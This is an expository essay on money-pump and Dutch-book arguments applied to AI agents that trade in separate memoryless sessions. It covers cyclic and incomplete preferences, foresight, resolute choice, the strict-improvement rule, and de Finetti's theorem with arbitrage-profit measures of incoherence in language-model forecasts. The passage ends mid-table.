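# Money pumps and Dutch books against AI agents that decide in separate sessions

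## Sessions, trades and sure loss

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is the equivalent for betting: a set of bets, each acceptable on its own, that together lose money in every possible outcome. Philosophers and economists use both as tests of rationality; the betting argument dates from the 1920s and the trading argument from the 1950s. The reasoning is that if you can be made to lose money for certain through trades or bets you are happy to accept, something is wrong with your preferences or your beliefs.

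The classical arguments concern a single person who remembers their earlier choices. AI agents built on language models often lack this memory. A firm may have one model make thousands of small purchases, sales or forecasts, each in a separate run with no memory of the others, while the counterparty keeps careful records. The counterparty might then lead the agent through trades that lose money whatever happens. This section defines the terms needed to work out when that is possible.

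### Separate sessions

A session is one run of a model that starts from a fresh context and leaves no record for later runs. The context is the text the model works from: its standing instructions, the offer it has to answer and any attached documents. Two sessions of the same agent share weights (the numbers fixed by training) and standing instructions, but not a history. If one session buys a ticket at ten o'clock, a session that starts at eleven has no record of the purchase unless someone writes it into the new session's context.

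Models are commonly run in separate sessions. In a basic API call, a program sends text to a model and gets text back, and the next call starts from nothing unless the program resends the earlier exchange. Firms also run parallel copies, say a hundred instances of one model handling a hundred customer requests at once, none of which sees the others' answers. Some chat products let the user switch memory off, so that each conversation stands alone. Many current products do have memory, though. They save notes about the user or search old conversations, and add what they find to the new context. Such a system can still forget a lot, because it keeps only what its notes include. For example, an assistant might remember a user's diet but not yesterday's prices, and a seller could take advantage of that.

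An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it sees in a session to what it does. The model and its standing instructions determine this rule. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent may accept an offer in one session and reject the same offer in the next. In that case, the policy determines the probability of each answer.

The principal is the person or firm whose money the sessions trade. A session has no money of its own and is often over before a bet pays out, so a loss means the principal's loss unless stated otherwise. The trader is the outside party who makes the offers. The trader knows no more about the world than the agent does, but remembers which offers each earlier session took, at what price, and what the principal holds as a result. This memory is the trader's only advantage, and it is a large one. A trader can ask fifty sessions the same question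 and record their answers before deciding which trades to propose, while no session can do the same to the trader.

Two features of a policy matter to a trader, preference and credence. An agent prefers X to Y if it picks X when it can have either. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) adds the plausible condition that anyone who really prefers X must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some fee, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead of Y. A credence is a degree of belief, read as the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet that pays 1. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) gives the general form. A bet that costs C and pays S if won is fair for an agent who would take either side of it. If the ratio C/S is the same for all the agent's fair bets on some proposition, that ratio is the agent's credence in it. The ratio stays the same only for moderate sums,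 since, as Kant had already noticed, a man who will stake one ducat on his opinion may refuse to stake ten.

### Three swaps, three dollars

Suppose a firm uses an agent to manage its hosting contract. Three contracts are on the market, and they rank as follows.

| Contract | Speed | Reliability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

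The standing instructions tell the agent to pay up to 1 dollar to move to any contract better than the present one on at least two of the three counts. This rule looks sensible, but it produces a cycle. C is better than A on reliability and support, B is better than C on speed and reliability, and A is better than B on speed and support. So the policy ranks C above A, B above C, and A above B. Gustafsson lists this two-out-of-three rule, which he takes from a 1954 paper by May, among several ordinary sources of cyclic preferences, along with majority voting.

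The firm starts with A, and a broker charges it 1 dollar per swap. The broker offers one session a swap of A for C, then a second session C for B, then a third session B for A, and each accepts. Every session followed its instructions correctly, but the firm has lost 3 dollars. It also holds A again, so the broker can repeat the cycle.

The firm has clearly lost money only once its swaps bring it back to the contract it started with. After one swap, it has paid a dollar for a contract that its own policy ranks higher, which is an ordinary purchase. The trader does not need to charge for every swap. In Gustafsson's standard version, the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only to return to A, which it could have kept for nothing.

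Forgetting makes the pump easier to run in one respect. Rabinowicz writes the fee as ε and the three options as x, y and z, and for a single person he needs the chain

x ≺ y − ε ≺ z − 2ε ≺ x − 3ε,

where ≺ means "is less preferred than". The preferences have to survive the fees as they pile up. A session that cannot see what earlier sessions paid has no pile to consider. It weighs one dollar against one swap, and if that trade looks good once it will look good the thirtieth time. (Sessions that could foresee the later offers, or that had no ranking at all between some of the contracts, would complicate the story.)

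### Two bets on the weather

Now suppose the agent trades bets on tomorrow's weather, each of which pays 1 dollar if it wins. The trader asks one session what it would pay for a bet on rain, and it answers 0.60 dollars. The trader asks another session, with the same forecast in its context, what it would pay for a bet on no rain, and it also answers 0.60 dollars. The trader then sells each session the bet it priced.

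| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought at 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both bets together | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The principal has paid 1.20 for two bets that together return exactly 1.00, and so loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. Yet each purchase was fair given the probability used by the session that made it. For the session that priced rain, the expected value is 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0. If the trader lowers the price to 0.59 per bet, both sessions expect a small profit, but the principal still loses 0.18 for certain.

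If the sessions pay p for a bet on rain and q for a bet on no rain, and p + q is more than 1, they are guaranteed to lose p + q − 1 per dollar of stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement works through the example with both prices at 0.51, for a loss of two cents. If the prices sum to less than 1, the trader buys both bets from the sessions instead of selling them, and keeps the difference. Prices must sum to exactly 1 to rule out a guaranteed profit for the trader, which is a special case of de Finetti's theorem about betting prices.

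Each session can be consistent on its own, even though the prices conflict between two sessions that have no contact with each other. The session that priced rain at 0.60 might well have priced no rain at 0.40 if asked, and the other might have done the reverse.

The example assumes that an agent will trade at prices that match its credences, which is open to some doubt. Rabinowicz points out that, in the classical setting, people are usually said to take fair bets because they maximise expected utility, but an agent whose credences break the laws of probability may not be doing that. A language model may state a 60% chance of rain and still decline to pay 60 cents for the bet. Its inconsistent statements put money at risk only if something makes it trade on them, such as an instruction to buy whenever the price is at or below its own estimate.

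### Sure loss, dominated outcomes and loss on average

A sure loss is a loss in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's full entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, explains that the loss is certain if the parties place and settle the bets. An agent with bad prices may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. It may even profit. If the trader had bought both weather bets from the sessions at 0.60 each, the principal would have collected 1.20 and paid out 1.00. Inconsistent prices therefore expose the principal to a sure loss, but a trader has to keep track of the prices and want the money for that loss to happen.

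A dominated outcome is a result that is worse in every possible case than another result the agent could have had. Every sure loss is dominated if the agent was free to refuse everything, because refusing would have cost nothing. But an outcome can also be dominated when no money is lost, so checking only for losses will miss some dominated outcomes. For example, a promotion might offer one session either a free bet on rain or 45 cents in cash, and another session either a free bet on no rain or 45 cents in cash (the bets again pay 1 dollar). If each session has a credence of 0.40 in the event it is asked about, both take the cash, and the principal gains 90 cents. If both had taken the bets, the principal would have gained 1 dollar whether or not it rained.

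Losing on average is a much weaker criticism of an agent than sure loss. If it rains on half of all days and the agent keeps buying bets on rain at 0.60, the principal loses ten cents a day on average, but wins forty cents on each wet day. The agent's forecasts are poor, but no combination of its trades guarantees a loss, and a trader who takes the other side can lose money on any given day.

### What counts as exploitation

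Even a fully rational agent can lose money to a better-informed trader, so Rabinowicz requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent. Gustafsson requires this too, and adds that a money-pump argument is compelling only if the agent knows in advance the whole scheme it faces.

Separate sessions make both conditions harder to meet. In the weather example, the trader knows nothing about the weather that the sessions do not. But the trader does know that one session has already paid 0.60 for rain. The session now pricing no rain does not know this, and could spot the trap at once if it did. Gustafsson mentions a looser condition, which he finds in Briggs (2010), that requires only that the exploiter behave as the agent expects. Standing instructions that describe the trader's habits could satisfy that condition. On the stricter reading, a loss across sessions does not show that any one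 session is irrational, though the principal still loses twenty cents. The loss does show a weakness in the arrangement (this policy, run in this way, opposite a trader who remembers), and that is more useful to someone deciding how to deploy an agent than knowing whether any one session was irrational.

Fraud and persuasion are neither money pumps nor Dutch books. If the bet on rain never pays, or the broker's contract C doesn't exist, the agent has believed a lie that a perfectly consistent agent could also have believed. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, agents never revise their preferences during a problem, and the trader exploits the preferences they already have. A salesman who talks the agent into wanting contract C has instead changed the agent's preferences.

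This last boundary is less clear for language models than in theory, because an offer is itself text and its wording may change the answer. One workable test is to reduce the offers to an accurate statement of their terms, present them to fresh sessions, and see whether the same trades go through. If they do, the trader has exploited the policy's preferences and credences. If the trades go through only with a sales pitch, the problem is manipulation, and consistency alone would not fix it.

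### Origins

The betting argument came first, and goes back to "Truth and Probability", an essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* dates the essay to 1926 and its publication, after Ramsey's death, to 1931. Ramsey remarked in passing that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could meet a cunning bettor and would then "stand to lose in any event". Scholars still disagree about what he meant to prove. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea central. His *La prévision* (1937) identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them "coherent" only if no one could turn them into a sure loss. Gustafsson cites a 1955 paper by Lehman for the name "Dutch book".

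The trading argument also dates from 1955. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the $1,000 difference in pay is big enough to matter. The head of department notices and offers him one change of post after another, taking a small bribe each time. The three philosophers got the story from Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The term "money pump" appeared ten years later, and Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and his colleagues were describing one in today's sense. He thinks they wanted to show that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made.

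Davidson and colleagues also raise a difficulty that applies almost unchanged to agents that run in separate sessions. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each could express a consistent ranking that he holds only at that moment. In that case, no set of choices could show that his preferences are cyclic. They respond by treating a preference as a disposition that a person or a firm has over a period of time, and particular choices as evidence for it. They would reconsider their judgment of Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind between choices. For an agent that runs in separate sessions, the obvious candidate for such a disposition is its policy. The weights and standing instructions stay the same from one session to the next, so a change of mind does little to excuse a cycle, though a different context or an unlucky random draw can look very much like a change of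 mind.

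## Money pumps and the part played by deciding separately

The broker in the hosting example took 3 dollars from a firm whose policy ranks contract C above A, B above C, and A above B. The policy may be at fault, or the choice to run it in separate sessions, or neither. The answer depends on a handful of premises that philosophers have debated for decades, and several of them look quite different when the agent has no memory.

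### The premises

A− is contract A with one dollar less in the bank. The firm prefers A to A−, and its policy ranks A− above B, since it will pay a dollar to move from B to A. In the standard pump, where only the last swap costs money, the broker offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B.

To get from this pump to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson relies on these premises:

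- An agent that prefers one thing to another will pay some small fee to get it. Otherwise an agent could escape by never paying for anything.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. "Knowingly" means that the agent knew the whole series of offers in advance and could have walked away from all of them.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
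- When an agent chooses, only the options it can still reach matter.
- The agent looks ahead and expects to choose rationally later, at least until it has made an irrational choice.

Gustafsson thinks one bad situation is enough because there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it happens to meet. On this view, it doesn't matter how rarely the agent meets a broker who would exploit it. A firm doesn't need this premise, because it cares how often these brokers turn up and how much they take. If none ever turns up, the cycle has cost the firm no money.

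### Foresight

The obvious objection to the standard pump is that an agent who foresees the later offers will not accept them all. Suppose that the firm's agent knows all three offers in advance, and that the broker leaves at the first refusal. The agent can then reason from the last offer back to the first (backward induction). At the last offer it would hold B and would pay for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A−, and since the agent ranks C above A−, it would refuse and keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C, which it ranks above A, so the agent makes that one free swap and stops.

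Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, blocked this escape by making the trader persistent. The trader makes exactly three offers and repeats any refused offer at the next stage, so the agent's final holding depends only on how many times it accepts.

| Swaps accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

The agent prefers the outcome in each row to the one in the row above, so it will accept the last offer whatever it holds. Knowing this, it reasons at the second offer that accepting will give it one more swap in total than refusing, which is always better. The same reasoning applies at the first offer, where it chooses between three swaps, which leave it with A−, and two, which leave it with B. The agent therefore accepts every offer and loses its dollar, even though it foresees the loss. It never chooses between A− and A, because refusing one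 offer no longer ends the sequence.

This argument relies heavily on backward induction. An agent that refused the first offer would have made a mistake by its own standards, and it might reasonably stop trusting itself to choose well afterwards. Gustafsson describes a pattern of expected mistakes that would make refusing the first offer the right choice. Each would occur at a point the agent could reach only through an earlier mistake.

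*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the difficulty by asking for the money at the start. The agent holds A. The trader first offers to swap it for A−, which is A less a dollar. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. At the last offer, the agent would take C. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first, it is choosing between A− and B, and it takes A− and pays the dollar.

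Here every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence of offers, so the agent needs to trust itself only at points it can reach without a mistake. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still trust itself at the second offer. Suppose that refusing the second offer were rational too. The agent would then expect to take C at the third, but it ranks B above C, so refusing the second offer is not rational. The agent would therefore take B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer then leads to B, which the agent ranks below A−, so that refusal is not rational either.

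Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the series backwards, one cent at a time, until the first offer is to keep A for slightly more than a million dollars. By the same reasoning, the agent should pay, provided that a one-cent difference in price doesn't change its rankings at any step.

### What a session can foresee

A session that does not know the schedule of offers cannot do any of this. It has to make what Gustafsson calls a myopic choice, treating the current offer as the only one it will ever get. That makes some pumps work better and others fail.

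| Pump | Agent that knows the schedule | Sessions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: a refusal ends the dealing | Swaps once and keeps C | Swap three times, end with A− |
| Persistent: the trader repeats refused offers | Swaps three times, ends with A− | Swap three times, end with A− |
| Up front: an acceptance ends the dealing | Pays at once, ends with A− | Refuse A−, refuse B, take C |

In the up-front pump, a session declines an offer to pay a dollar for what the firm already has. The next session declines B because it prefers A, and the one after that takes C for free. So although this pump is a better philosophical argument than the others, it is useless to a broker who deals with uninformed sessions. That broker should use the standard pump, which is also the simplest to run.

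Suppose instead that the standing instructions describe the broker's habits, including all three offers and their order. In the standard pump, a session that can see the firm's current contract can work out which offer it is facing. It must also predict what later sessions will do, which is easier for it than for a person because those sessions will run on the same policy. It can then avoid the pump as the person with foresight does. The same knowledge doesn't help against a persistent broker.

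Knowing the schedule is also not enough if a session plans ahead without considering whether later sessions will follow the plan. Gustafsson calls this naive choice. Such an agent might reasonably aim for B, which it can get without paying, and so accept the first two swaps. The session that then holds B is offered A−, prefers it to B, and pays to swap. If the broker can keep making offers indefinitely, backward induction has no last offer to start from.

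### Exploitable only if it decides separately

All these pumps have one thing in common, which Rabinowicz made the centre of his 2014 paper. The agent settles each offer by itself, when it arrives. If it chose one combination of answers to all the offers, it would never choose to accept all three swaps, because a simple sum shows that refusing them all leaves it with the same contract and more money. Rabinowicz concludes that a trader can exploit a competent agent that breaks a constraint of rationality only if the agent decides separately. By "competent" he means that the agent can do the logic and the arithmetic, and prefers to be better off. (An agent that pays 1.05 dollars for a bet certain to return 1 dollar loses on a single offer, so the fault there is confusion.)

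On this view, the constraints are conditional advice: an agent should avoid cyclic preferences if it is going to decide separately. Rabinowicz thinks the advice applies most strongly to choices spread over time. Someone considering several bets at once would need "artificial blinkers" to assess each one in isolation, whereas someone choosing over time often finds it difficult or impossible to bind their future choices. Separate sessions are an extreme case of choices spread over time, but an agent that receives a batch of offers in one context can consider them together.

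An agent with cyclic preferences ranks each of the three contracts below another, so it may seem unclear what it would choose if it decided on everything together. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that this alone showed cycles to be irrational, even without a pump. Rabinowicz replies that the agent might find A worth choosing from the full set of three, even though it would choose C over A if offered only those two. He calls such a cycle benign, and calls a cycle vicious if nothing in the full set is worth choosing. In neither case would the agent choose A−, which is A minus a dollar. But a benign cycle does not protect an agent that decides separately, because the trader shows it only two contracts at a time. A firm that tests its agent by asking it to pick from the whole list could easily miss a cycle of this kind.

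Levi also rejected money pumps spread over time. In 2002 he argued that bets offered all at once can expose irrationality, because the agent could refuse them all and do better in every case. In a pump that runs over time, the agent controls only its present move and can only predict the rest. It can never choose, at any one moment, to refuse all three swaps, so it never passes over a better option. Its preferences cost it money, as a tax would. Whether to change them to avoid the loss depends on the circumstances, and Levi compared doing so to the fox who decides that the grapes were sour.

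Rabinowicz answers by changing the example so that the agent could settle the whole series at the start but doesn't. Refusing everything is then available to it in the same sense as it is to someone who considers several bets at once but takes them one by one. Levi replied in 2006 that an agent that ignores options it has is irrational for ignoring them, whatever its preferences. Rabinowicz finds this far too demanding, since everyone ignores most of their options most of the time. He would require only that the options an agent considers cover every possibility, and that when it considers an option, it also considers at least one alternative that beats that option in every case, if any is available. An agent that decides separately passes this test because, although it never considers refusing everything, it never considers accepting everything either.

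Levi's 2002 argument seems correct for separate sessions but irrelevant to the firm. No session can refuse all three swaps, so none overlooks an option it had. Rabinowicz's amended example fits the firm rather than any session, because the firm wrote the standing instructions and could have written "stay with contract A". Even if the firm treats the loss as a tax, it can still want to know how large it is.

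### What can still be reached

The premise that only reachable options matter is called decision-tree separability. A decision tree maps the choices an agent may face and where each one leads. Under separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach. When the agent holds B and can have A− for a dollar, A is out of reach, so it is irrelevant that the agent could once have kept A.

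The rival view is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the hosting cycle, it could plan to stay with A and then refuse every swap, including those it would otherwise want. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen justified this by treating the plan as a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves that can benefit them all.

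Gustafsson defends separability by asking how a plan is supposed to bind the agent later. He finds six answers and rejects them all.

| How the plan binds | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent follows it against its own preference | That preference already covers everything the agent cares about, so acting against it is irrational |
| Adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences | If the agent has to give up its preferences to be safe, they were at fault |
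| Adopting the plan removes the ability to deviate | Planning leaves that ability intact, and a real lock would be an extra option that the original problem does not contain |
| The agent has a higher-order preference for keeping to plans | This belongs among its ordinary preferences, which the argument already covers |
| The agent counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | The reasons for the plan have lapsed, so it is irrational to care about the plan for its own sake |
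| The agent follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | Nothing seems irrational about deviating when it has no preference either way |

Much of this depends on treating a lost opportunity as a sunk cost. A defender of resolute choice will say that this assumes what is in dispute, and it's hard to see how either side could persuade the other. Rabinowicz took a middle position in 2000. He agreed that a trader cannot exploit a resolute agent, but argued that rationality does not require an agent to be resolute, because it applies to actions one at a time.

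### When missing memory imposes separability

This dispute hardly matters for an agent that runs in separate sessions. When the agent holds B and is considering whether to pay a dollar for A, it cannot take into account that the firm once had A for nothing, because the current session's context contains no record of it. Even if rational agents ought to keep to their plans and remember what they gave up, the broker still gets the dollar from this one.

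The pump is therefore a better predictor of losses, because the premise that philosophers could reject is now a fact about the deployment. But a loss no longer shows that the agent's preferences are irrational, since an agent with the same preferences that remembered its plan might have lost nothing.

Forgetting differs somewhat in its effects from accepting separability. An agent that accepts separability still knows where it is in the decision tree, but a session may not. If it doesn't, it has to give the same answer, or the same probability of each answer, at every point that looks the same to it. A session can still follow a plan that it doesn't remember making, because the standing instructions are included in every context. The instruction "stay with contract A whatever the broker offers" applies to the third session as much as to the first. Gustafsson's doubts about locks don't carry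 over to software either, since a firm can withdraw the permission to trade. Missing memory rules out only plans that depend on history, such as "buy A back unless we started with it".

### Options that do not compare

Suppose the firm notices the cycle and tightens the rule. The agent may now rank one contract above another only if the first is at least as good on every count, including price, and better on at least one. This removes the cycle, but the policy no longer ranks A against B, because A is faster and B is more reliable.

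If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would take whichever came with an extra dollar. But an extra dollar doesn't decide the choice here, because A− is still faster than B and B is still more reliable. Philosophers call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and call preferences with gaps incomplete.

Gaps allow a different pump. The broker offers B for A, and since neither is better, a session may well accept. The broker then offers A back in exchange for B and a one-dollar fee, which would leave the firm with A−. Since neither A− nor B is better, another session may accept. If both accept, the firm has paid a dollar to end up with the contract it started with.

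Neither session has to accept, which is why Gustafsson doubts that this works as a way to exploit the agent. The agent may stop at B, and the trader has then given up B for A and earned nothing. With separate sessions the trader's odds are much better. Suppose the policy accepts at random half the time when it has no ranking. The trader can make the second offer to one fresh session after another, since later sessions have no record of earlier refusals, and the chance that at least one of five accepts is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The trader can also repeat the whole cycle without limit, because under the firm's new rule no fee is high enough to make B rank above A.

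An agent with foresight can avoid this pump by being careful. Gustafsson argues that if swapping A for B might lead to A−, and cannot lead to anything better than A, it is irrational to swap. He then uses this caution to build a pump that does compel the agent. It begins with A, and the trader makes four offers, any of which ends the dealing if the agent accepts:

1. A−, which is A less a dollar
2. A less two dollars
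3. B
4. B less a dollar

At the fourth offer the agent might take B less a dollar, since it does not rank that below A. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with something worse than B, but nothing better, so a careful agent would take B. At the second offer its choice would then be between A less two dollars and B. It ranks neither above the other, so it might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A less two dollars, and could not lead to anything it ranks above A−, so it pays one dollar at the start.

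Like the up-front pump against cycles, this pump works only on an agent that knows the schedule. A session that doesn't know the schedule compares A− with A and refuses. It is vulnerable instead to the simple exchange of A for B and back.

### A rule that needs a record

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences: an agent that has turned down an option must never choose anything it ranks below that option. An agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A, so it may keep B or take something better than A, but it will not take A−.

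Thornley argues that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that it knows the offers in advance and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and D. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if B is worse than A, so that the rule excludes B, and D is worse than B. But then D is also worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options. This proof fails for cyclic preferences. In the standard pump, an agent that has swapped A for C has turned down A, so the rule excludes B, which the agent ranks below A. The agent has to keep C, although it prefers B.

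Gustafsson replied that the proposal is a form of resolute choice (the last row of the table above). He argues that an agent holding B has no reason to rule out A−, because A− is no worse than anything it can still get. This objection does not depend on the agent having a poor memory. He also argues that avoiding money pumps cannot be the whole reason for the rule, since an agent could avoid them just as well by completing its preferences.

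Separate sessions have trouble with the rule only because of poor memory. Whether or not a session would have a reason to refuse A−, it cannot know that the rule applies. Its context contains contract B and an offer of A for a dollar, and would contain the same things if the firm had started with B. Applying the rule therefore requires a record of what earlier sessions turned down, which the current holding does not provide. If the preferences are transitive, the record could be shorter because it can omit any rejected option that ranks below another rejected option. The higher one already rules out everything the lower one does.

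### A rule that needs none

Under a simpler rule, strict improvement, an agent swaps only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds now. A session that follows this rule refuses to exchange A for B because neither is better, so the money pump never starts.

The rule blocks every money pump of this kind, as long as the preferences contain no cycles and each session can see the present holding. Let h₀ be what the firm holds at the start, and h₁, h₂, …, hₙ what it holds after each accepted swap. Every swap was a strict improvement, so

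h₀ ≺ h₁ ≺ h₂ ≺ … ≺ hₙ.

Suppose a trader has pumped the firm, so that hₙ is h₀ with less money and hₙ ≺ h₀. Adding this to the end of the chain gives a cycle, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works from any point in the chain, so the firm never ends up with something worse than a contract it held along the way. Refused offers don't affect the argument, because they leave the firm's holdings unchanged. The proof doesn't require the firm to have memory or foresight, and it allows any number of gaps in the firm's preferences.

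Each session has to see the money held as well as the contract. For example, an agent might value contract B at zero and cash held with it in full, but value contract A at 50 cents and cash held with it at only a third. These preferences have no cycles. A session that holds A accepts B plus 60 cents, since 0.60 is more than 0.50. If the next session sees contract B but not the 60 cents, it will pay 90 cents for A, since 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 is more than zero. The firm then has A again and is 30 cents poorer. If the second session had seen the balance, it would have compared 0.60 for staying with 0.40 for swapping, and refused. A session can safely ignore the balance only if adding the same sum to both options never changes how the agent ranks them.

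All the sessions must also rank things the same way, and how far language models do so is an empirical question. The rule does not help when preferences are cyclic, because the agent strictly prefers each contract in the standard pump to the one before it. The proof covers only swaps of a single visible holding. Sessions that each manage part of a larger position can be perfectly consistent and still make a combined loss.

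If the preferences are transitive as well as free of cycles, sessions that follow strict improvement obey Thornley's rule without keeping his record. Suppose that a session holding h refuses X, and that the firm later ends with something ranked below X. That final holding is either h itself or an improvement on h, so X must rank above h. But then the session would have accepted X. (This assumes that offers come one at a time.)

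Strict improvement also avoids the dispute over separability, since it depends only on what a session holds and what it could have instead. It even defeats the pump that Gustafsson built from caution, which works because the agent might take B less a dollar at the last offer. An agent that knows it follows strict improvement can predict that it would keep A at that offer and at every earlier one. Gustafsson would object that the agent has no reason to resolve a gap in favour of what it already holds. That may be so, but the policy still determines what each session will do, and the trader makes no money from the agent.

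Sessions that refuse every trade that is not a strict improvement forgo some gains. Suppose one dealer will exchange B for the firm's A, and another will give A plus 10 dollars for B. Making both trades would earn the firm a certain 10 dollars, but the sessions refuse the first because B is not a strict improvement on A. An agent that knew both offers and kept a record could collect the money under Thornley's rule. By keeping A, the firm ends with a dominated outcome, though no one has pumped it. Gustafsson treats a missed gain as less serious than a loss to an exploiter. He points out that when the offers form an endless series, each better than the last, even agents with impeccable preferences have to forgo some sure gain.

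The starting point also matters more than it should. A firm keeps whichever of contracts A and B it begins with, even if it would be happier to have begun with the other for reasons its instructions don't mention. If a contract expires and the agent has to pick a new one, the rule gives no guidance between options it doesn't rank.

How much the firm forgoes depends on how wide the gaps are. Under its every-count rule, a session that holds A will turn down B plus a thousand dollars, because A is still faster. If the firm would gladly take a thousand dollars for a slower contract, its instructions leave out some of its preferences. It could recover most of the forgone gains by writing down how many dollars a given amount of speed is worth, provided that every session applies the same figure.

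## Dutch books against probabilities stated in separate sessions

When two sessions each paid 0.60 for opposite bets on the weather, the inconsistency was easy to spot, because the prices of a bet on rain and a bet on no rain have to sum to 1. An agent that prices dozens of related events may be inconsistent in ways that can't be found by comparing two prices at a time. De Finetti's theorem gives the conditions under which a Dutch book exists against a set of prices, and a routine calculation finds the most profitable one. Researchers have recently run this calculation on language models that answered each question in a separate session.

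### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent states a probability for each of several events and will buy or sell bets at those prices. The stated probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability. By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

Coherent prices are safe from Dutch books. Under the distribution that the prices fit, every bet has an expected profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money for the trader in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one.

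The theorem also implies that a trader can guarantee a profit against any incoherent prices, even when the incoherence is hard to notice. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to each of three claims about tomorrow's weather: exactly one of Paris and Rome gets rain, exactly one of Rome and Oslo does, and exactly one of Paris and Oslo does. Any two of these forecasts are compatible. But each city is either wet or dry, so at least two of the three must have the same weather, and at most two of the claims can be true. Suppose a trader sells the agent a bet on each claim for 0.80 dollars, and each bet pays one dollar if its claim is true. The trader collects 2.40 dollars and pays out at most 2.00.

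The theorem is only one step in the philosophical argument that rational agents should have coherent credences. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out such arguments in three premises, the second of which is the theorem. If a firm's agent trades at the prices it states, the theorem alone shows when the firm's money is at risk.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that the theorem makes coherence easy to test, because the tester needs a model's answers and the logical relations between the events but doesn't need to know which events happened. A model that passes would also pass any other test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

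### The most a trader can guarantee

To measure how incoherent a set of prices is, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit per unit staked that a trader can guarantee. List the outcomes that the events can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader bets against it. The trader's profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events, so the arbitrage profit is

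max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The trader chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. Without the limit on the total stake, the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding these stakes is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly when there are few outcomes.

The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any one probability. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces this result to 2002 and 2015 work on measuring incoherence.

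To see why the two are equal, suppose first that some coherent forecast is within d of the stated probability for every event. If that forecast were right, each bet would earn the trader at most d per unit staked on average. A guaranteed profit can't be more than the average profit, so the trader can guarantee at most d per unit staked.

The trader can guarantee as much as the distance. To show this, we can treat the betting as a game in which the trader chooses the bets and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes. By the minimax theorem, the game's value doesn't depend on who moves first. If the opponent moves first, the trader puts the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the opponent's. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast.

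In the weather example, the coherent forecast nearest to 0.60 and 0.60 is 0.50 and 0.50, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the principal lost 20 cents on two bets with a combined stake of 2 dollars.

Andrews and Sarkar give a less obvious example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but when asked about the whole range from −1 to 1, the model gave 0.8167. A trader would buy one-dollar bets on the two smaller ranges and sell a one-dollar bet on the whole range.

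| Trader's bet | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys −1 to 0 at 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
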